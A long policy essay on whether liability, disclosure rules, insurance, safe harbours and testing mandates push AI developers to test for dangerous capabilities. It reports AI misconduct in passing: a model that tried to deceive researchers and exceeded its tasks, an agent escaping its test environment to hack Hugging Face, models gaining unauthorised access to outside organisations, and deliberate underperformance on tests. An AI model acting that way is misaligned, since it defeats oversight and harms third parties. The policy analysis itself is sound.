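But a plaintiff still has to prove the case, and a developer's own tests can supply the evidence. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts in product cases have long accepted a company's safety reports and risk analyses as proof that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it, and a developer that never tested has no such reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where fear of liability leads companies to call lawyers before safety engineers and to hide what investigators find. Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) points out that developers of medical AI can even design the records on which their later liability will depend.

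Under a negligence rule, developers will probably run the tests their competitors run, since skipping a standard test looks careless, but have less reason to go further. A new, more thorough test could expose a danger that no court would have blamed them for missing.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Governments could stop developers from hiding bad results by requiring them to publish what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a duty can also lead companies to learn less about their products' risks.

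In their model, each firm can pay *k* to learn *h*, the harm its product is likely to cause. Buyers bear that harm, so they pay less for a product they believe is riskier. They know how risks vary across products but can't see whether a particular firm has investigated.

When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but a silent firm might simply never have looked. That uncertainty protects the firms that found something bad. If buyers expect harm *s* from a silent firm, then investigating is worth

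∫₀ˢ [π(*h*) − π(*s*)] *f*(*h*) d*h*

to the firm, where π is its profit at a given level of expected harm and *f* describes how likely each level is. The integral stops at *s* because the firm gains only from results better than buyers would assume. A worse result costs it nothing except *k*, since it can say nothing.

Under mandatory disclosure, the firm must publish bad results too. Investigating is then worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) to the firm, which is the average profit when buyers know the true harm minus the profit when they assume the average harm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always less than the value under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms investigate. Either regime can be better for society, because a duty to publish tells buyers about the bad results firms find but leads firms to find fewer of them. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm's reward for investigating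 also tends to be too small. With a straight-line demand curve, it is exactly half of society's gain.

The result depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, firms that take due care in making the product don't pay for the harm, so the problem remains. Under strict liability, the problem disappears, because buyers who know they will receive full compensation don't mind how risky the product is.

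AI differs from this model because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon are mostly not the developer's customers. Sales might therefore barely fall if customers learned that an AI system could help an attacker. Developers then have less commercial reason to hide the danger or to look for it. A bad test result could still bring lawsuits or government restrictions, which would give developers more reason not to test.

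A government can respond by requiring developers to investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure duties would clearly be desirable if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do so. American rules, for instance, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. A law on AI tests could easily have the same weakness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) is more optimistic about a duty to keep records that outsiders can examine. It argues that developers otherwise have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger, and that the duty would let courts and the public judge how carefully a company had looked.

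### Tracing the harm to the model

The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. A victim who does find out still has to show that the model made a difference. A developer can also argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise developers could leave their safeguards weak and still rely on the defence.

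If the developer in the example can pay for all the harm but expects victims to recover only a fraction of it, it stops testing once that fraction falls below about 28%. Strict liability would help because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes strict liability for frontier developers in a model bill that also gives victims six years to sue after discovering the injury. The extra time would help victims whose injuries surface late, but not those who never find out that a model was involved.

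### Harms too large to pay for

A leading developer could easily pay 200 million dollars, but in a catastrophe that costs hundreds of billions, it would be in a similar position to the developer with a limit of 40 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, any further harm makes no financial difference to it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

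A testing mandate alone would not make such a developer add safeguards. If the test found the capability, releasing the model without safeguards would cost the developer 40 in damages. Releasing it with safeguards would cost 50 (30 for the safeguards and 20 for the remaining harm), so the developer would release the model without them. A developer that could pay between 50 and 70 would add safeguards if it knew of the danger but would not buy the test voluntarily, so a testing mandate would be enough. If the developer could pay less than 50, the mandate would also have to require it to act on the result.

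*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes changing tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Weil would apply strict liability to certain AI harms and expand the use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When victims sued over a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct had risked, so companies would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. Weil acknowledges two legal obstacles in his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. He expects that legislation would be needed.

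The proposal also depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. Weil accepts that it would work poorly where company leaders expect few such warnings, and that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without much reducing the risk of a large one. He would address the second problem by tying punitive damages closely to how far precautions against the small harm would also have prevented the large one. This seems hard to do for a biological weapon, because the first serious misuse could be the catastrophe itself.

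Insurance could provide the missing money. Weil would require developers to carry cover that increases with the dangerous capabilities they expect before training and measure before release. Of his proposals, this does the most to encourage testing directly, because a developer would need to measure those capabilities to get insured. It would also help when a company's leaders underrate the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake.

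Ordinary insurance may have the opposite effect. If the premium is the same whether or not the developer tests, the insurer pays for the harm and the developer saves the cost of the test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company can be better off staying ignorant even when information is free and the insurer prices the risk correctly. A cautious company that tests risks a much higher bill, whereas one that doesn't can pay a steady average premium. In the example, that premium would be 20, against an average of 7 with testing, so a large company would still test. Companies have more reason to stay ignorant when safeguards are less effective.

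Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). But insurance can't replace liability because, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate cover people already have and could raise their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them.

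Experts disagree about how much to rely on liability. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. For the gravest harms, a developer may be unable to pay or may escape suit, and both possibilities favour regulation. They seem to matter more than the developer's knowledge, which does little good if the developer has no reason to use it.

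### Why developers test anyway

One objection is that developers already test more than this theory predicts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine of them as work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. It also discusses several motives for safety research that don't depend on lawsuits. A serious accident would damage the reputation that helps a developer attract staff and customers, and some safety work improves the product. Developers also run their models on their own systems, so they may be the first to suffer if a model misbehaves.

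OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a strong example of a developer looking for problems in a valuable product and giving it up because of what it found. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

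But these problems with the model's behaviour would have made it a worse product. Few businesses want an assistant that lies to them and uses their software without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, though, may be an excellent product for everyone else. Safeguards against that misuse can even annoy paying customers when the model refuses a legitimate question about biology.

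OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might have, because it still had recent products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and new Sol and Luna models the week before. A company with nothing else to sell, or with a rival about to overtake it, would find the same decision much harder.

The case also doesn't show how OpenAI would behave without liability, since it could already be sued for negligence and fear of lawsuits may have been one of its reasons. The public also hears about tests that lead a company to cancel a launch far more easily than about tests nobody ran. Reputation has the same weakness as the market in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because outsiders often can't tell a developer that found nothing from one that hardly looked. Voluntary testing is therefore less dependable for capabilities that would hurt only people who aren't customers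 than for faults that customers would notice.

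## Safe harbours for developers, for outside researchers and for test results

If liability and reputation don't produce enough testing, legislators can reduce the legal risk of testing. Three different kinds of rule that do this are called "safe harbours". A developer shield limits claims against a company that has tested its model or met a standard. A researcher shield protects outsiders who probe a company's model without its permission. A results shield stops opponents from using a test as evidence against the company that ran it.

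Lawyers also use "safe harbor" in a more modest sense. In Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it means a clause in the Illinois, California and New York laws that lets a developer comply by following a designated, substantially equivalent regime. This saves companies from duplicating compliance work.

### Shields for developers

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* already protects a company from liability for a violation that it discovers through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The clause doesn't require the company to report or repair the violation. A company that relies on an internal review must also substantially follow a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's, but this condition doesn't apply to red-teaming. The law separately gives companies 60 days to cure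 a violation and document how they did it after the attorney general notifies them, but a company with a valid red-team defence could win in court without curing the violation.

The Texas defence gives developers very little reason to look for dangerous capabilities. It applies only when the attorney general sues for penalties or a court order under the same law, and the penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured. It doesn't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary tort law. The law's prohibitions also depend mostly on intent. It bans developing a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime, for example, so a developer whose model can explain how to make a pathogen breaks no rule if it didn't build the model for that purpose. Red-teaming for dangerous capabilities is therefore unlikely to uncover a violation. Another clause protects the developer when someone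 else uses the system in a prohibited way, whether or not the developer tested it.

California considered a much larger reward. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, originally offered a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if a private body had certified the AI model or application and the certification was still valid when the injury occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The attorney general would choose the certifying bodies, whose plans had to address risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that businesses using a certified product would have the same defence. A company could knowingly put cars on the road with seriously faulty but certified self-driving software and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one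 of them.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version. The change removed most of the legal protection, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. By July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill had become a voluntary scheme of standards and auditors. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

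The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect AI developers when their product makes an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card, which is a technical document covering the training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. It must also warn professionals about known failure modes. The Act would not protect developers that act recklessly. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* records no progress beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee.

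The RISE Act defines an error as output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a foreseeably harmful way, or as a failure to do what the product claims to do. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is not an error under this definition, so the bill has little bearing on dangerous capabilities, where the danger usually comes from correct answers.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, including through biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer needed a public safety plan, which the bill had no means of enforcing, and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

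| Rule | What earns protection | Claims it affects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law | Discovering the violation through testing | State actions under that law | A court |
| SB 813 as first proposed | A valid certificate | Personal injury and property damage, except intentional misconduct | A private certifier chosen by the attorney general |
| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing automatic; an audit counts as evidence | Lawsuits over harm from AI | A court, weighing all the evidence |
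| RISE Act proposal | Publishing documents and warning professionals | Errors in professional services, except through recklessness | A court |
| Illinois SB 3444 proposal | Publishing a safety plan | Catastrophic harm, except intentional or reckless | A court |

### Whether a shield leads to more discovery

Supporters of liability shields for developers have a reasonable case. Without a set standard, a developer can't know whether a jury will later decide it tested too little. Expert bodies can update a standard more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters because the technology changes quickly. Companies may also accept outside scrutiny that the law doesn't require if they get protection in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the RISE Act's sponsor, argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that "predictable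 standards" would encourage safer development, and denies that her bill creates blanket immunity.

But a certificate rewards a developer only for running the tests on the list. A developer that tries a new kind of test gains no extra protection, as under a negligence rule, and may lose its certificate if it finds a danger. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warns of a "check-the-box" approach in which a certified developer has little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. Companies that deploy the product would have a reason not to examine it, because ignorance would help them show that they had not caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

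The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the shield would matter most when the safety standard was inadequate. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a company that met a demanding one has a strong defence without a new law. This argument is persuasive, but it leaves out the cost of fighting a lawsuit to the end, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

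OpenAI has changed its position on liability protections for developers. In March 2025 it proposed them for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government to review their models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A month later, an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbour and had never meant to endorse it, according to a report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

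In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law that reject broad immunity. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility", which leaves room for narrower ones. Anthropic (2026) goes further, arguing that compliance with a federal regime shouldn't by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would instead strengthen liability by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026).

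### Protecting outsiders who test without permission

Academics, journalists and independent security researchers often find flaws that a company's own staff missed, but they can get into trouble for looking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes three legal obstacles they face in the United States.

- Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is exactly what a safeguard test tries to do. The company can close the researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal, and may be able to sue.
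- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. How the law applies to prompts that trick a model into misbehaving is a complicated question.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers found this law enough of a hindrance that they asked for an exemption.

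Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Some researchers responded to the uncertainty by choosing milder problems to study or sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence shows that the fear is real, but it comes largely from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had all decided to do such research, so it can't show how many others were deterred from starting.

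They proposed that companies offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would commit not to sue researchers who act in good faith, to treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, and to waive conflicting terms of service. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts, with an appeal process for mistaken suspensions. Companies could also let universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers, so that access would depend less on personal connections at the company. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

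Under the proposal, protection depends on what the researcher did, so a criminal couldn't claim it merely by calling an attack "research". The proposal also keeps the company from being the only judge of good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, which left researchers exposed whenever a finding embarrassed the company.

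A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Under US Justice Department policy since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy covers work on security flaws, and getting a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen may not count as finding one in the usual sense. Longpre and colleagues therefore extended the idea of good-faith research to all behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, and suggested that governments might need to write protection from prosecution into law.

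Companies and governments have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, published a template promise for AI research that companies can adopt. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules on testing and publication. But in October 2024 American copyright officials refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms and not from Section 1201. If that is right, the promise not to close accounts helps researchers more than the promise not to sue.

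Disclosing a flaw in a model is more complicated than disclosing one in ordinary software. A software company can usually fix a flaw with an update. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, and training a model to refuse it may leave close variants working. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, proposes standard flaw reports and a centre that would pass them to every affected company. Letting researchers publish a flaw after 90 days puts useful pressure on slow developers, but publishing a working method for extracting weapons instructions could still do serious harm. In such cases, the researcher could announce that the flaw exists and give the method only to developers and the government.

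Even broad legal protection for outside researchers can't replace testing before release, because most of them can use a model only once it is public, and only with its safeguards on.

### Tests that would themselves be crimes

Directly testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse imagery can itself be an offence, because the tester has to try to produce it, and making or possessing it is a serious crime in Britain and the United States. A company can't waive that law. Testers can use substitutes, such as checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce pornography, but they then have to guess whether it could combine the two.

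In November 2025 the British government introduced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that allows ministers to authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether models can generate child sexual abuse imagery. The testers must work under conditions meant to keep the material secure. This approach selects testers beforehand, whereas Longpre and colleagues would judge researchers afterwards by their conduct. Selection in advance makes sense here, because the images are harmful in themselves and a general exemption for anyone claiming good faith would be easy to abuse. However, independent researchers whom ministers haven't authorised still can't check the results.

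### Keeping test results out of court

A developer may be willing to test its models but fear that the written results will be used against it in court. A self-audit privilege addresses this fear by letting a company withhold its own safety review from an opponent in a lawsuit. The idea gained support in American courts in 1970, when a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital meetings at which doctors had reviewed patient care, because he thought doctors would otherwise stop criticising one another candidly. Federal courts have generally been reluctant to extend the privilege, but Oregon created one for environmental audits by statute in 1993, and many other states passed similar laws.

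A privilege normally covers the company's report but not the underlying facts, which others can still investigate. If a factory withholds its audit, its neighbours can still sample the river. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may be unable to gather their own evidence. To show what the model could do on the day of the attack, they would need enough computing power to repeat the test on the same version with its safeguards removed. By then, the developer may have withdrawn that version, and its results could be the only good evidence. A privilege would therefore harm these victims more than it harms a factory's neighbours, and it would keep the public from learning about a danger that still exists.

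The Texas law does not protect test results from the attorney general, who can demand the measures a company uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations. A company that red-teams in Texas therefore gains a defence against the state's penalties, but it also creates records that the state can collect.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose to reward disclosure instead of secrecy. Under its audit policy, which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2000, a company that finds, discloses and corrects a violation of environmental law can avoid the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days of discovery, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.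 The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and victims can still sue.

Research gives the policy mixed support. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Reporting was also more common where companies had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. A later study by the same researchers found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those found through the EPA's ordinary enforcement, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

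More disclosure also doesn't prove that companies are finding more problems, because they may be reporting ones they already knew about. Leniency seems to bring out more reports, particularly when companies think an inspector might find the problem anyway, but the worst problems seem the least likely to be reported. An AI version of the policy would probably need a credible chance that someone other than the developer will test the model.

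Another difficulty with copying the policy for AI is that the EPA rewards only voluntary discovery, so a violation that a company finds through legally required monitoring doesn't qualify. If the law required developers to test for biological capabilities, findings from those tests wouldn't qualify either, and the policy would reward only what a developer found by going beyond them. That might be good, since developers usually have too little reason to do more than the law requires.

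### A danger found, reported and released

Suppose a developer finds during testing that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer tells the government at once and starts building a filter to block such requests. But a rival is about to launch, so the developer releases the model before the filter works. Three weeks later an attacker uses the model, and people die.

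In Texas, the developer probably did not violate the state's AI law, because it never intended to encourage a crime. If it had violated the law, discovering the violation through red-teaming could still protect it from the state's penalties, even if it never fixed the problem. The families could bring an ordinary injury claim, and the test would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

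SB 813 as first proposed would have blocked the families' claim if the model's certificate was still valid on the day of the attack. Releasing a model with a known danger may well be reckless, but only intentional misconduct would have defeated this defence. The presumption that replaced it would have let the families use the developer's own report to challenge the certificate. The law as enacted lets the court weigh that report together with an audit.

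The RISE Act wouldn't apply, since the attacker was not a professional serving a client and the instructions the model gave were correct. If a fault in the model had instead injured a doctor's patient, the developer could have kept its immunity without repairing the fault, as long as it had documented the fault clearly and published the required documents, and no court found the release reckless. The bill gives developers 30 days to update the documents when a fault is discovered after release. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer's protection from liability for the attack would also have depended on whether it had been reckless, provided the attack was large enough to count as a catastrophe.

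A safe harbour for researchers would protect an outsider who discovered in the first week that the filter didn't work and reported it, but it would give the developer no protection. Such a report might have led the company to withdraw the model before the attack.

A self-audit privilege could keep the developer's test report from the families, even though the government had already seen the warning. Some state laws on environmental audits remove the privilege if a company fails to pursue a repair with reasonable diligence. The developer would argue that it was working on the filter, and the families would answer that diligence meant waiting to release the model.

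A policy like the EPA's would refuse leniency because of the deaths, and the families could use the report in court. The 60-day limit for repairs would still suit AI badly. A factory can correct its records while it keeps operating, but a model can do irreversible harm before it is repaired, and a developer can't take back published weights. An AI version should end the protection on the day the developer releases the model without fixing the danger.

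## Laws that require developers to test their own models

Liability and safe harbours leave the decision to test with the developer. Four laws take away some of that choice from developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws contain three different duties, and a developer can meet one while neglecting another:

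- to run tests that meet a standard the developer did not write
- to publish a plan describing how it tests
- to keep to the plan it published.

The AI Act requires developers to run tests, while the state laws mainly require them to publish a plan and follow it. Under the state laws, developers therefore choose which tests they are legally required to run.

| Law | Must tests meet an outside standard? | Must the developer publish its plan? | Must it keep to the plan? | Start | Highest fine |
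|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the "state of the art" | In summary, if it signed the code of practice | Yes, if it signed the code | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes | January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
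| Illinois SB 315 | No, but it requires independent audits | Yes | Yes | Enacted in 2026 | $3 million for a repeat violation |

### What the AI Act and its code of practice require

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used enough computation. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the same law, calls for evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent testing.

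These few lines are not detailed enough for an engineer to plan a test. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission and that appeared in July 2025. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it, although Meta declined to when it came out. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Developers that sign can still be found in breach, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

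Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other serious risks. They must complete a full assessment before release and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. The code lists many acceptable methods, including question sets, red-teaming and trials with human participants. It also requires some open-ended testing for problems that nobody predicted.

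The appendices, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, set three conditions for a rigorous test. The result must be accurate under the test conditions, which can mean running enough trials and keeping the test questions out of the training data. It must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it.

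The rules on elicitation address many of the reasons tests miss capabilities. Developers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the attackers they are considering would, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have when used. They must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Their evaluators need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the score. Developers must separately test whether their safeguards withstand attack.

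Outside evaluators must test the model as well, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from immaterial increases, and there must be no sign of a materially different or greater risk. The second exception applies if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then treat the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Few organisations can test for nuclear or biological risks, so developers could rely on this exception often.

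The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable under these criteria. The code therefore sets an outside standard for the tests but largely lets the company decide which results are acceptable.

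The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives a report on each model. The report includes all the relevant test results, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the reasons for going ahead. It is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not see the full results until three weeks after the public starts using the model. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

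### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, and evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available if those don't settle the matter.

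A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, did not delay this. It postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked what access outside evaluators get and what developers do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. These are good questions because a company can hire an outside tester, give it a week with the public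 version of a model, and ignore the findings.

The first hard case concerns tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies and found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

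Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to a model in testing. But Article 55 expressly requires developers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and a duty to test before release would mean little if it began only on release day. It is harder to argue that the Act covers a model the company never sells. If the exemption is read to include such models, a developer could use a highly dangerous model internally without any duty under the Act to test it.

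Enforcement also depends on having enough people who can judge a test. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They also wanted the Commission to make its recruitment more like that of Britain's AISI, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and headhunts them from AI companies.

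### What California, New York and Illinois require

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies as a result, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a minimum standard for their quality.

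In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds independent audits of large developers. Illinois acts passed in the spring ordinarily take effect the following January. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but within 15 days in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with a federal proposal. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

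Suppose a developer plans to test its model for biological risk by asking it 200 multiple-choice questions about viruses, using the public version with all its refusals in place. The company will release the model if it scores below 90%. The model refuses half the questions and scores 45%, so the company releases it and publishes the result accurately.

This developer probably complies with all three state laws if its framework covers the other required subjects. It set a threshold, ran the test and did what it had promised. But California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could violate that ban by announcing that the test had shown the model to be harmless. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company followed its plan, but the audit wouldn't improve the plan.

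The same test would fall well short of the EU's standard. The refusals hid the model's capabilities, the company didn't try to match an attacker's efforts, and a question set can't show whether a novice could use the answers. The AI Office would have a strong case under Article 55 if its staff read the report closely enough to notice these flaws.

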